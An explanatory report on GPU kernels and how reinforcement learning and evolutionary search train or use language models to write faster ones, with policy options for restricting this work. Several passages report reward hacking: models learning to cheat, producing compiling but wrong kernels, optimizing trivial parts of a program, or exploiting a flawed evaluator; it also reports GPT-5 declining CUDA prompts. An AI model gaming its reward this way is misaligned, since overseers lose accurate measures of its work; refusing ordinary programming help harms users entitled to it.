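# GPU kernel optimization as a dual-use training domain for AI systems

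## What a GPU kernel is and why its speed matters

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Manufacturers first sold GPUs for drawing images on screens. The same chips now do most of the arithmetic in neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A GPU kernel is a program that runs one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). A language model runs a long series of kernels to produce each word.

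Two kernels can produce the same output even though one runs several times faster. The faster kernel gets more work out of the same hardware, both in inference, when a company runs a finished model to answer its customers, and in training the next model. Developers now use language models to write kernels because a computer can check and time the results without a human judge. Skill at writing kernels therefore lowers the cost of running current AI products and may also lower the cost of building their successors.

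### Moving data and doing arithmetic

In a machine with a GPU, the main program runs on the ordinary processor (the CPU) and launches kernels on the GPU. Each launch runs many copies of the kernel's code, called threads, in parallel. There are often millions of threads, according to *Programming Model*, a chapter of NVIDIA's guide for programmers. Each thread uses its index to compute which item of data to handle. Threads run in blocks, and each block stays on one streaming multiprocessor, the unit that does the computing. Blocks may run in any order, so the programmer must divide the work so that no block waits for another's result.

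A GPU stores the numbers a kernel works on in two kinds of memory. Global memory is large, but slower than the small registers and shared memory inside each multiprocessor. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022) gives figures for NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU. The A100 has 40 to 80 gigabytes (GB) of global memory, which delivers 1.5 to 2 terabytes per second. Each of its 108 multiprocessors has 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory, with bandwidth estimated at 19 terabytes per second. This on-chip memory totals about 20 megabytes, far too little for a language model, so a kernel fetches its inputs from global memory, computes, and writes its results back there.

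Whether fetching data or computing takes longer depends on the operation's arithmetic intensity, the number of arithmetic operations per byte moved. An operation with high intensity is compute-bound, meaning only faster arithmetic would shorten it. One with low intensity is memory-bound, and its multiprocessors spend most of their time waiting for data. Horace He (2022), in *Making Deep Learning Go Brrrr From First Principles*, compares the multiprocessors to a factory and global memory to a distant warehouse. Enlarging the factory doesn't increase output if supplies can't arrive any faster. He also accounts for overhead, the time the CPU and its software spend preparing and launching kernels.

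A small calculation shows how lopsided the balance can be. The task is to multiply each of a billion 32-bit (4-byte) numbers by a constant, add a second constant, and apply ReLU, a common neural-network function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list occupies 4 GB. NVIDIA specifies 3.35 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 67 trillion 32-bit operations per second for the H100, the A100's successor.

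With a separate kernel for each of the three steps, every kernel reads 4 GB and writes 4 GB. The total is 24 GB, which takes about 7.2 milliseconds even at full bandwidth. The three billion arithmetic operations need less than a tenth of a millisecond. A single kernel can instead read each number once, do all three steps while the number sits in a register, and write the result once. It moves 8 GB and takes about 2.4 milliseconds. In CUDA, NVIDIA's language and toolkit for programming its GPUs at a low level, the whole kernel is short:

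```
__global__ void scale_shift_relu(const float* x, float* y,
                                 float a, float b, int n) {
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) y[i] = fmaxf(a * x[i] + b, 0.0f);
}
```

The line that begins with "int i" computes the thread's index, and the line below it processes the number at that index. Joining operations this way is called fusion, and it makes this task three times as fast without changing the arithmetic.

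Extra arithmetic can add almost no running time while a kernel is memory-bound. Horace He had an A100 repeatedly double every number in a list inside one fused kernel, and the running time did not rise noticeably until he reached 64 multiplications. Hazy Research's *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (2025) takes fusion much further, describing a single kernel for an entire pass through Llama-1B, a small language model. The Stanford group reports that the kernel used 78 percent of an H100's memory bandwidth and beat existing systems by more than 1.5x. At that level of bandwidth use, a rewrite that moves the same data on the same chip could gain at most a further 1.28x.

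### Tiling

Fusion avoids trips to memory between operations, but matrix multiplication uses each input number many times within a single operation. To multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, a naive kernel fetches a full row and a full column for every number in the output. Without caching, it would read about 550 GB from memory, which would take 164 milliseconds on an H100, while the arithmetic would take about 2 milliseconds at the 32-bit rate above.

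Tiling solves this problem. The kernel computes the output in square tiles of, say, 128 by 128 numbers. Each block of threads loads the strips of input its tile needs into fast memory, piece by piece, and uses each number it loads for 128 outputs. This cuts memory traffic by a factor of 128, to about 4.3 GB, which takes about 1.3 milliseconds to transfer, and the multiplication becomes compute-bound.

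*FlashAttention* applied both tiling and fusion to attention, the operation that relates each token (a piece of text) to the others in a transformer, the architecture of most current language models. For N tokens, attention produces an N-by-N table of scores. The softmax function turns each row into positive weights that add up to one, and attention uses these weights to mix information from the different tokens. Standard code wrote the table to global memory and read it back between these steps.

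Softmax looks hard to tile, because it needs the largest score in a row and the sum over the whole row before it can finish any part. Dao and colleagues process the row in blocks and keep two running values, the largest score so far (m) and the sum so far (s). When a new block arrives, the kernel takes the larger of the two maxima as m_new and corrects the sum:

s_new = e^(m_old − m_new) · s_old + e^(m_block − m_new) · s_block

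The kernel rescales the partial output to match. After the last block, the result equals that of standard attention, apart from rounding, and the full table has never left the chip. For training, the kernel recomputes parts of the table when it needs them again, which adds arithmetic. On an A100 with the medium-sized GPT-2 model, operations rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 GB and running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

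### How people write kernels

CUDA lets the programmer control individual threads and the placement of data. Triton, a higher-level language based on Python, lets the programmer describe operations on whole tiles and has a compiler assign the threads. *PipeWeave* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that code in either language compiles to the same kind of machine instructions on an NVIDIA chip.

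Most AI researchers write in neither and instead use PyTorch, a Python library in which each line of a model's code calls ready-made kernels. By default, PyTorch executes one operation at a time. It cannot fuse operations because fusion requires knowing what comes next, so it would launch three separate kernels for the calculation above. PyTorch also includes a compiler, torch.compile, which analyzes a stretch of code as a whole. The compiler generates fused Triton kernels, according to the tutorial *Operator Fusion*, which cites the relevant file in PyTorch's source code.

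A claim that a new kernel is faster involves a reference implementation, which is the existing code whose output the kernel must reproduce, and a baseline, which is the code engineers time it against. The speed-up is the baseline's running time divided by the new kernel's. The fused kernel above has a speed-up of 3x over PyTorch run as written, but it would have little or no speed-up over torch.compile, which can perform this simple fusion automatically.

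A speed-up is also easy to mistake for the percentage of time saved. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues, 2020) reported a speed-up of at least 1.30x over general-purpose frameworks in training part of BERT, an early transformer. It projected a saving of $3.6 million on the $12 million cost of training GPT-3, which appears to treat 1.30x as a saving of 30 percent. A 1.30x speed-up shortens a run by 23 percent, which would save about $2.8 million. The reported speed-up for the whole of BERT was only 1.19x.

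### Where the time goes, and who can shorten it

Transformers spend most of their running time on matrix multiplication and attention. Zhang and colleagues timed Qwen2.5-32B, a mid-sized open model, on four A100 GPUs. While the model read a prompt, matrix multiplication took 72.7 percent of the time and attention took 8.2 percent. While it generated its answer, matrix multiplication took 65.1 percent and attention 17.8 percent. Much of the remaining time was spent on communication between the four GPUs.

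The two phases call for different improvements, and a kernel that is excellent for one may be mediocre for the other. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) found that reading a prompt is compute-bound, since the model handles all the prompt's tokens at once, whereas generating an answer token by token is memory-bound.

Operations that do little arithmetic can also take up much of the running time. In BERT training on the older V100 chip, Ivanov and colleagues found that matrix multiplication made up 99.8 percent of the arithmetic but only 61 percent of the running time. The other operations took the remaining 39 percent, nearly all of it spent moving data. Later work such as *FlashAttention* has reduced the time lost to moving data, and in the figures for Qwen, operations other than matrix multiplication take a smaller share of the time.

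Few people can write kernels that come close to a chip's limits. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) gives no count of them, but argues that the work requires knowledge of both algorithms and hardware. For example, threads run in groups of 32 that execute the same instruction together, so if half of a group takes a different branch of the code, the other half sits idle. A block of threads that needs more registers than the multiprocessor has will not launch. Scaling Intelligence Lab, which created *KernelBench*, a set of kernel-writing tasks for language models, expects a researcher with a new variant of attention to need weeks of kernel writing before they can test the idea fairly.

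Much of this work also becomes outdated as chips change. By Zhang and colleagues' count, NVIDIA has released four chip architectures since the A100's, and each shifts the bottleneck. On Blackwell, matrix arithmetic became much faster, but the units that compute exponentials for softmax lagged behind. *FlashAttention* is now in its fourth version. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026) reports that in a typical step of that version on Blackwell, the exponentials and the matrix multiplications each take 2,048 clock cycles, so the programmer has to make them overlap. NVIDIA then doubled the speed of the exponential units in Blackwell Ultra. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026), NVIDIA reports changes to the matrix units, exponential units and memory in the next generation, Rubin.

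Once experts have tuned a kernel for a chip, there is little speed left to gain. In the tuned Blackwell kernel, removing every idle cycle of the matrix units would add only about 3.7 percent to throughput. Larger gains are probably available on new chips and in operations that no expert has had time to tune, so an automated kernel writer would be most useful there.

### Training, search and three places for a restriction

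In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and an algorithm changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring attempts more likely. An environment is a task together with the software that runs and scores attempts at it. Kernel writing suits RL well because the software can score a new kernel by running it on random inputs, comparing its output with that of the reference implementation, and timing it.

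Search means generating, testing and revising many candidate programs without changing a model's weights. It does not require a language model. NVIDIA's CompileIQ starts with a population of compiler settings, times the kernel that each one produces, and mixes and mutates the best settings for the next round. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose the candidates. A search produces one faster program, whereas reinforcement learning (RL) produces a model that is better at writing kernels in general, and anyone with access to that model can reuse the skill.

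Dual use usually refers to technology with both civilian and military applications. Here it means that kernel work helps both ordinary commercial computing and the faster development of more capable AI. *Resource-aware Computation-Communication Overlap for multi-GPU ML Workloads* (2026) observes that matrix multiplications take a large share of the time in both training and inference. But training also runs the network backwards to work out how each weight should change, and it spends much time exchanging results between GPUs. A kernel made for inference may therefore need more work before it helps a training run, although the skill of writing it carries over more readily than the code.

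A government or an AI company that wished to restrict kernel work could act on training, on search or on use:

- **Training.** Developers could leave kernel tasks out of the training mix, the whole set of data and tasks on which a model learns. The short name for this is exclusion.
- **Search.** A rule could limit who runs automated searches for faster kernels, on which kernels, and with how much computing power.
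- **Use.** A finished model could refuse to write or speed up kernels, for some users or for all of them.

A restriction at one of these points does not restrict the others. A company could leave kernels out of a model's training and still use that model to search for faster kernels, relying on the model's general programming ability. It could also train a model on kernels and have it refuse customers' requests for kernel work, while letting its own engineers keep using it without that limit.

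Exclusion is the most far-reaching of these proposals because it is meant to keep models from learning to optimize kernels. It would be justified if it slowed the development of more capable AI enough to outweigh the harm to everyone else who needs fast kernels. That depends on how much language models actually speed up kernels and how much kernel speed limits AI development.

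## How kernel writing becomes a reinforcement learning task

### One training step

A kernel-writing task starts from a short PyTorch program and code that generates test inputs. Most training studies use the format of KernelBench, a task set from Scaling Intelligence Lab. In this format, the program is a Python class named Model, and accompanying functions set the size and number format of its inputs. The language model must write a replacement, ModelNew, that produces the same output using new kernels. The task includes no example solution, so nobody has to write a fast kernel for it beforehand.

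Once the model has answered, the environment runs a series of checks:

1. It inspects the code and rejects answers that contain no kernel of their own.
2. It compiles the code. An attempt that doesn't compile usually earns nothing.
3. It runs the new kernel and the reference on the same random inputs, five sets of them in KernelBench, and compares the outputs.
4. It times the kernels that pass, after a few untimed runs to warm up the chip, and compares the result with the baseline's time.
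5. It converts these results into one number, the reward.

The tests for correctness and speed vary. In *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026) reject a kernel if any number in its output is off by 0.001 or more, and time the rest over 100 runs. Some tolerance is necessary because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding.

The training algorithm must then determine which attempts to make more likely. Several of the studies use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) had their model make 16 attempts at each task. They scored a correct kernel at 0.3 plus its speed-up, and an incorrect one at zero.

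Suppose a model makes four attempts. Two fail, one is correct but runs at 0.5x the baseline's speed, and one is correct and runs at 1.5x. The scores are 0, 0, 0.8 and 1.8, with an average of 0.65. GRPO subtracts this average from each score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.74, which gives −0.88, −0.88, 0.20 and 1.55. It then changes the model's weights so that code like the fastest kernel becomes more likely, code like the slow but correct kernel becomes slightly more likely, and code like the two failures becomes less likely. If all four attempts had failed, every difference would be zero and the model would have learned nothing from the task.

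### Why trainers like these tasks, and what they cost

Good kernels are too rare for a model to learn to write them by imitation alone. According to Scaling Intelligence Lab, CUDA made up only 0.073 percent of The Stack, a widely used collection of code. Tehrani and colleagues count 96 million Python samples in a later version of that collection, but only 18,162 samples in KernelBook, a public dataset that pairs PyTorch programs with Triton kernels. Compilers can generate more such pairs, but a model trained on them to imitate the compiler also inherits the compiler's limits.

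Reinforcement learning avoids this shortage because it needs only PyTorch programs to start from, and these are plentiful. The reward is also graded, since a correct kernel can keep getting faster until it reaches the limits of the chip. In an ordinary programming task, code either passes its tests or fails them, so a model that always passes has nothing more to learn.

The method depends on the model getting some attempts right at the start. Baronio and colleagues first tried a model with 7 billion parameters (weights), which learned to cheat instead of writing kernels. Tehrani and colleagues found that the rewards of three open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters soon stopped rising. Teams working with small models therefore usually begin with a cold start, a stage of supervised training in which the model imitates a larger model's solutions.

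Scoring kernels takes more hardware than scoring ordinary code. Each attempt must run alone on a GPU, because a second program would distort the timing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built KernelGYM, the environment described in *Dr. Kernel*, around this rule. A central server queues the attempts and sends each GPU one at a time. Faulty kernels often crash or make invalid memory accesses, so KernelGYM starts a new process for every attempt, and a monitor restarts any GPU worker that stops responding.

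Training produces many kernels to test. In Kevin's final training run, each step covered 8 tasks, with 16 sequences of 4 kernels per task, for a total of 512 kernels per step and about 20,000 over the run's 40 steps. For *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) set aside 128 GPUs just for checking and timing kernels. They also kept only tasks whose reference program takes between 1 and 100 milliseconds, because timings of very short programs are mostly noise and long programs hold up the queue.

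Tehrani and colleagues stored evaluation results and reused them whenever the model wrote the same kernel again. This happened for about 16 percent of kernels and avoided 227.6 hours of evaluation in three weeks. If those evaluations were of typical length, the remaining ones took roughly 1,200 hours, equivalent to two or three GPUs running around the clock. A university group could run a modest version of this training. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on two A100s, using a compressed copy of the model to save memory.

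### KernelBench and fast_p

KernelBench has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 has 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication. Level 2 has 100 short sequences of operations, which a good kernel can fuse. Level 3 has 50 complete networks, including a miniature GPT and AlexNet, an early image classifier. A higher level isn't always harder for a language model, because on Level 1 its kernels are often compared with ones that NVIDIA's experts have tuned, while Level 2 leaves more room for improvement through fusion.

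The benchmark's measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks whose kernel is correct and has a speed-up greater than p:

fast_p = (number of tasks with a correct kernel and speed-up > p) / (number of tasks)

Here are five invented kernels, each for a different task:

| Kernel | Result | Speed-up | Counts towards fast_1 | Counts towards fast_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Does not compile | none | No | No |
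| B | Wrong output | 5.0x | No | No |
| C | Correct | 0.8x | No | No |
| D | Correct | 1.4x | Yes | No |
| E | Correct | 2.6x | Yes | Yes |

Two of the five kernels count towards fast_1, so it is 40 percent, and one counts towards fast_2, so it is 20 percent. When p is zero, the measure is the share of kernels that are correct, here 60 percent. Kernel B is incorrect, so it does not count at any threshold, however fast it runs.

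Many papers also report an average speed-up, which depends heavily on how they treat failures. The three correct kernels above have a mean speed-up of 1.6x and a geometric mean (the cube root of their product) of 1.43x. If the failed kernels, A and B, count as zero, the mean over all five is 0.96x, which looks like a slowdown. Baronio and colleagues count failures as zero, whereas Dai and colleagues take the geometric mean of correct kernels only, so their averages aren't directly comparable.

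The number of attempts matters just as much. QwQ-32B, the open model Kevin was trained from, produced a correct kernel in 11 percent of attempts on average, with eight rounds of revision allowed per attempt. When Baronio and colleagues gave it 16 attempts per task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, it solved 56 percent of tasks.

In February 2025, the best models on KernelBench, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, beat PyTorch run as written on fewer than 20 percent of the tasks, with a single attempt at each. A year later, Dai and colleagues reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, did so on 90.4 percent. Part of the difference comes from easier conditions, since Claude had tools and up to 200 turns per task. Still, with a general model scoring 90 percent, KernelBench has little room left to show progress, at least against that baseline.

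### Designing the reward

Rewarding only correctness tends to produce safe, slow kernels, while rewarding speed too strongly leads the model to take risks that break the code. Kevin's score is a compromise that gives a fixed 0.3 for correctness and the rest for speed.

Baronio and colleagues also tried giving partial credit for code that merely compiled or ran. The model then learned to write kernels that compiled but produced wrong results, so they dropped the idea.

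A raw speed-up is a noisy thing to reward. Some tasks have a slow reference that almost any kernel can beat by a wide margin, and on others a gain of 10 percent is excellent work. A single mistimed run can also look like a huge success. Liu and colleagues cap the speed-up at 3x for this reason. Dai and colleagues abandon the ratio altogether and use four steps:

- −1 for an incorrect kernel
- 1 for a correct kernel that is not clearly faster than PyTorch run as written
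- 2 for one that takes at least 5 percent less time than PyTorch run as written
- 3 for one that also takes at least 5 percent less time than torch.compile's version

To test the stepped reward, a second model was trained on the raw speed-up instead. It wrote correct kernels on 96.8 percent of tasks, compared with 98.8 percent for the model trained on the stepped reward. But it beat torch.compile on only 60.4 percent of tasks, compared with 96.8 percent.

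The weight on correctness can likewise decide what a model learns. Tehrani and colleagues pass the score of a correct kernel through an S-shaped curve that keeps it between 0 and 1:

reward = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1 + speed-up − 1.8)))

By this formula, a correct kernel earns at least 0.31, however slow it is. One that matches torch.compile earns 0.55, and one that is twice as fast earns 0.77. Most of the available reward therefore comes from being correct and about as fast as the compiler. After training, GPT-5's share of correct kernels rose by 33 percentage points, but the share that beat torch.compile rose by only 7. Tehrani and colleagues give two reasons for this gap: the reward formula, and the fact that the trained model solved harder tasks on which speed is difficult to gain.

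Liu and colleagues ran into a subtler problem, which they call lazy optimization. During training, the share of kernels with any speed-up kept growing, but the share with a speed-up above 1.2x stalled after about 100 steps. The model had learned to write a kernel for some trivial part of the program, such as a final sum, and leave the rest to PyTorch. In one case its kernel accounted for 0.014 percent of the program's GPU time, compared with 86 percent for the new kernels in a well-fused solution.

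They considered two explanations. The first was that the training was numerically unstable. Correcting for this made the learning curve smoother, but the share above 1.2x still stopped rising at the same level. The second was that the reward didn't distinguish trivial changes from useful ones. So they added a term to the reward equal to the fraction of GPU time spent in the model's own kernels, and discarded most training examples in which that fraction was low. The share above 1.2x then rose substantially, which supports the second explanation.

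Another approach is to reward different parts of an answer separately. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a plan first and then the code. A good plan can fail because of one wrong index in the code, and correct code can be slow because the plan was poor, so the plan is rewarded for the speed-up and the code for correctness alone. Woo and colleagues tried all four ways of pairing the two rewards with the two parts, and this one worked best. They also give the plan only a tenth of the code's weight in training, so that the model has time to learn to implement one kind of plan before its plans change.

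All of these rewards depend on running the kernel. Mahmud and colleagues add a score for the code itself. They trained a small neural network on pairs of fast and slow kernels, using features such as how the threads access memory and how often they wait for one another. The network's score gives the model some information about why a kernel is fast, which a timing alone does not. But the score only estimates speed, so a model could learn to write code that resembles fast kernels without being fast.

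### Passing credit between turns

Engineers rarely write a fast kernel on the first try, so they measure each version and revise it. Multi-turn training follows the same process. In each turn, the model writes a kernel and then sees the compiler's errors or the measured speed, which it can use in its next attempt.

When a good kernel appears on the fourth turn, the trainer has to decide how much credit the first three deserve. If each turn gets only its own score, the model has no reason to write a slow first version that leads to a fast one later. If every turn gets the best score in the sequence, a useless turn earns as much as a useful one. Baronio and colleagues chose a compromise in which each turn receives its own score plus a discounted share of the later ones:

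R_t = r_t + 0.4 · r_(t+1) + 0.4² · r_(t+2) + …

Suppose four turns score 0, 0.8, 0 and 1.8, and the discount is 0.4. The last turn receives a reward of 1.8. The third turn failed, but it receives 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72 because a fast kernel followed it. The second receives 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 1.09, and the first receives 0.4 × 1.09 = 0.44 although its kernel didn't work. Baronio and colleagues also tried a discount of 0.8 and tested the best discounted score in place of the sum. The sum with a discount of 0.4 gave the best results over eight turns.

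Kevin was trained to revise its kernels over multiple turns. It solved 82 percent of the test tasks, the same share as a model given ordinary single-turn training on the same tasks, but its mean speed-up was 1.10x, compared with 0.85x for the single-turn model.

Liu and colleagues use a similar sum with no discount and correct a flaw in how GRPO handles it. GRPO compares each attempt with a group average that includes the attempt itself, which scales every update by 1 − 1/N for a group of N attempts. This shrinks updates by about 6 percent with 16 attempts and by half with two. Groups often get smaller in later turns because some attempts run out of space or end early, and a rare success on a hard task also raises the average it is compared with. Liu and colleagues' version leaves each attempt out of its own average, and in their experiments it kept improving after ordinary GRPO levelled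 off at around 200 steps.

In CUDA Agent, the model works in a command-line environment instead of following a fixed cycle of attempts. It can edit files, compile, and run a profiler (a tool that shows where a program spends its time). It has up to 150 turns during training and receives a single reward at the end. The first trial collapsed after 17 steps. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of CUDA in the model's earlier training, which led it to assign some CUDA tokens such low probabilities that rounding errors distorted the updates. They solved the problem by first training the model on single attempts, then having it imitate its own successful sessions, and then starting the full training.

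### Where the tasks come from

Baronio and colleagues trained Kevin on 180 of the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels and tested it on the other 20, plus 80 new tasks they wrote in the same style. Other teams used training tasks from outside KernelBench. Liu and colleagues took tasks from ByteDance's cudaLLM collection, and Woo and colleagues took 11,000 from KernelBook. Dai and colleagues gathered operations from two standard Python libraries and had a language model chain up to five of them into each task. They had 6,000 tasks after removing those that were too easy, too slow or too similar to KernelBench's.

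The kind of training task can matter more than the number of tasks. Tehrani and colleagues trained versions of GPT-5 on different sets of tasks and tested them on KernelBench problems that none of the versions had seen. Without this training, GPT-5 solved 36 percent. Training on 100 random tasks from public code raised this to 41 percent, and training on 1,000 raised it to 58 percent. But training on only 100 tasks from KernelBench itself raised it to 57 percent. Some of a model's gain on a benchmark evidently comes from familiarity with that benchmark's style, which probably helped Kevin's results too. Still, skill carries over to some extent. Woo and colleagues got better results on sequences of operations when they trained only on single operations than when they trained on both.

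*KernelZero* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed set of tasks with a second model, the Proposer, which writes PyTorch programs. The Coder then writes kernels for them. Both models start as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. The Proposer receives a list of two or three PyTorch functions that tend to occur together in real code and must build a working program from them. Automatic checks discard programs that don't match the list, fail to run or produce invalid numbers.

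The Proposer earns the most for tasks that the Coder solves about half the time. If a fraction c of the Coder's kernels for a program are correct, the Proposer's reward is

1 − 2 · |c − 0.5|

The Proposer's reward is 1 when 8 of the Coder's 16 kernels are correct, 0.5 when 4 or 12 are correct, and zero when none or all are. This suits GRPO, which learns from differences within a group and gains little from a task on which all attempts succeed or all fail. The Coder receives 1 for each correct kernel, plus a speed bonus only if at least half of its kernels for that program are correct. The two models train in alternation, 20 steps each, for four rounds. As the Coder improves, tasks it used to solve half the time become too easy, so the Proposer has to find harder ones.

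Ke and colleagues measured the Proposer's contribution by freezing it halfway through training while they continued to train the Coder. The Coder then wrote correct CUDA kernels on the first attempt for 64.4 percent of Level 2 tasks, compared with 69.6 percent when the Proposer kept learning. On Level 1, the difference was less than one percentage point.

These gains are small compared with those from the cold start. Before any reinforcement learning, Ke and colleagues had a larger model produce solutions to some 72,000 existing kernel problems and trained the Coder on the correct ones. That stage raised the Coder's share of correct CUDA kernels on Level 1 from 6.5 to 70.6 percent, and the reinforcement learning that followed added about five percentage points. KernelZero shows that the reinforcement learning stage can work without a fixed set of tasks, but the Coder gained most of its skill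 from the fixed set used in the cold start.

### What the training achieved

The table gives one or two main results from each study. Where a team used a cold start, the "before" result was measured after it, so the difference shows what reinforcement learning added.

| Study | Model before RL | Tasks for RL | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baronio and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 180 | Correct, best of 16 tries | 56% | 82% |
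| | | | Mean speed-up over PyTorch as written, best of 16 | 0.53x | 1.10x |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base with cold start | From cudaLLM | Speed-up above 1.2x over PyTorch as written, Level 2 | 5.6% | 20.0% |
| Woo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B with cold start | Single operations from a pool of 11,000 | Correct, Level 1, best of 10 tries | 64% | 88% |
| Dai and colleagues | Seed1.6 | 6,000 | Faster than torch.compile | 27.2% | 96.8% |
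| Tehrani and colleagues | GPT-5 | 1,000 | Correct, one attempt | 43.7% | 77.0% |
| | | | Faster than torch.compile, one attempt | 14.8% | 21.8% |
| Ke and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with cold start | Written by the Proposer | Correct CUDA kernels, Level 1, one attempt | 70.6% | 75.8% |

Every model improved, and the gains in correctness are too large to be explained by the choice of measure. The evidence on speed is weaker. Kevin's 1.10x speedup over PyTorch is an average that counts only the best of 16 tries for each task. Averaged over all tries, with failures counted as zero, the speedup is 0.40x. Since 46 percent of tries produced a correct kernel, the correct ones averaged about 0.87x, which is slower than PyTorch. GPT-5's kernels also remained slower than torch.compile's on average after training, with a geometric mean speedup of 0.81x.

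The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. Of the Level 2 kernels written by Liu and colleagues' larger, 14-billion-parameter model, 25.6 percent were more than 1.2 times as fast as PyTorch run as written, but only 1.9 percent beat torch.compile by that margin. The shares for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet dropped just as sharply, to 3.6 and 3.0 percent. Most of what these models had learned to do on Level 2 was evidently the kind of fusion that a compiler already does automatically.

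CUDA Agent is the exception. It beat torch.compile on nearly every task, with a geometric mean speed-up of 2.11x. In their abstract, Dai and colleagues give its win rates on the three levels as 100, 100 and 92 percent, but their detailed results give 97, 100 and 90 percent, which agree with the overall rate of 96.8 percent. CUDA Agent had several advantages over the other models in the table. Its base model, Seed1.6, has 230 billion parameters, it could work on each task for up to 200 turns, and Dai and colleagues counted the fastest correct kernel from each session.

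Claude Opus 4.5, with the same tools and number of turns but without the special training, beat torch.compile on 66.4 percent of tasks. That score is a fairer baseline for judging the training than Seed1.6's starting score of 27.2 percent. The comparison dates from early 2026, and newer general models may have closed some of the gap. All of these teams tested their own systems, and Tehrani and colleagues did so on behalf of Makora, a company whose product writes kernels. Each team also had to guard against reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task.

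### What frontier developers disclose

Exclusion concerns the training mixes of the largest general-purpose models, and the published studies reveal little about those. CUDA Agent comes closest, because some of its researchers work at ByteDance Seed, which develops the Seed models, and the team started from one of the laboratory's large general models. But the paper describes the training of a specialist model derived from it, so it is unclear whether ByteDance uses the same tasks to train the models it offers to customers. The team has also put its 6,000 tasks online, where any other developer can use them.

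The GPT-5 study is similarly limited as evidence about OpenAI, because Makora added the kernel training after the model was finished. The results concern what an outside company can do with such a model. Before that training, GPT-5 could write a correct Triton kernel on the first attempt for 43.7 percent of the tasks. It might have learned this from kernel tasks in OpenAI's own training, from kernel code and manuals on the internet, or from programming in general. None of these papers contains the evidence needed to tell these sources apart, and the same uncertainty applies to Claude Opus 4.5's results. Excluding kernel tasks from training would directly remove only the first source.

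Dai and colleagues report that they couldn't include OpenAI's GPT-5 models in their comparison because the models consistently declined to respond to prompts about CUDA. Liu and colleagues had no such trouble when they asked GPT-5 for Triton kernels, and neither did Makora. Dai and colleagues don't explain the refusals, which may have been a deliberate limit or a side effect of something else.

Much of the strongest work does not train a model to write kernels. According to *CompoundingKernel* (2026), most of the best recent results on new hardware come from searches that use a frontier model with fixed weights.

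## How search finds faster kernels without retraining the model

Google and Meta both use search to speed up code that runs in their data centres. The model's weights stay fixed, but its proposals can improve during a search because the prompts for later attempts include the best kernels found so far.

### The evolutionary loop

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate programs, makes altered copies of the better ones and tests the copies. The idea is several decades old, but older systems altered programs with handwritten rules, which were hard to design and could miss what mattered in a particular field. A language model can read the code and propose the kind of change an engineer might try.

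In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which applies this method to programs of up to several hundred lines. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that works roughly as follows:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is code that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
2. The software picks a parent program from its store, along with a few others to serve as inspiration, and puts them in a prompt with their scores.
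3. A language model replies with an edit, usually a block of existing code to find and a new block to put in its place.
4. The software applies the edit, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program.
5. Promising programs go into the store with their scores, and the software returns to step 2.

A search that always chooses the fastest program as the parent can get stuck. Suppose one stored kernel takes 7 milliseconds and another takes 10 but fuses two more operations. Small edits might bring the first no lower than 6.5 milliseconds, while fixing the second kernel's memory accesses could bring it down to 4.

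AlphaEvolve divides its population of programs into islands that evolve separately, so that one early success can't take it over. It also borrows from MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each type instead of only the best overall. The types can depend on traits such as length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which describes using the system to speed up encryption code.

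Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many proposals quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional better ones. Thousands of proposals were enough for a search, whereas FunSearch, the laboratory's earlier system, used millions. Each candidate program ran on small, easy tests first and moved on to tests that needed more compute only if it did well, so little compute was spent on faulty programs.

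To test whether the store of past programs mattered, Novikov and colleagues also ran a version that gave the model the same initial program every time. This version did markedly worse on both mathematical problems they tried, so the gains didn't come only from querying the model many times.

Much of the human work goes into setting up the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. An evaluator for kernels is easier to set up, since a reference implementation and a clock provide most of what it needs. But a search will exploit a flaw in its evaluator, as happened with the AI CUDA Engineer, an early kernel-writing system from the company Sakana AI.

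### A better program or a better model

Search can use the same evaluator as reinforcement learning, but it produces a better program rather than a better model. A developer therefore trains the model once but has to repeat the search for each new operation or chip, and often for a new range of input sizes.

A search doesn't need access to a model's weights, so anyone who can send prompts to a strong model can run a search and switch to a better model the day it comes out.

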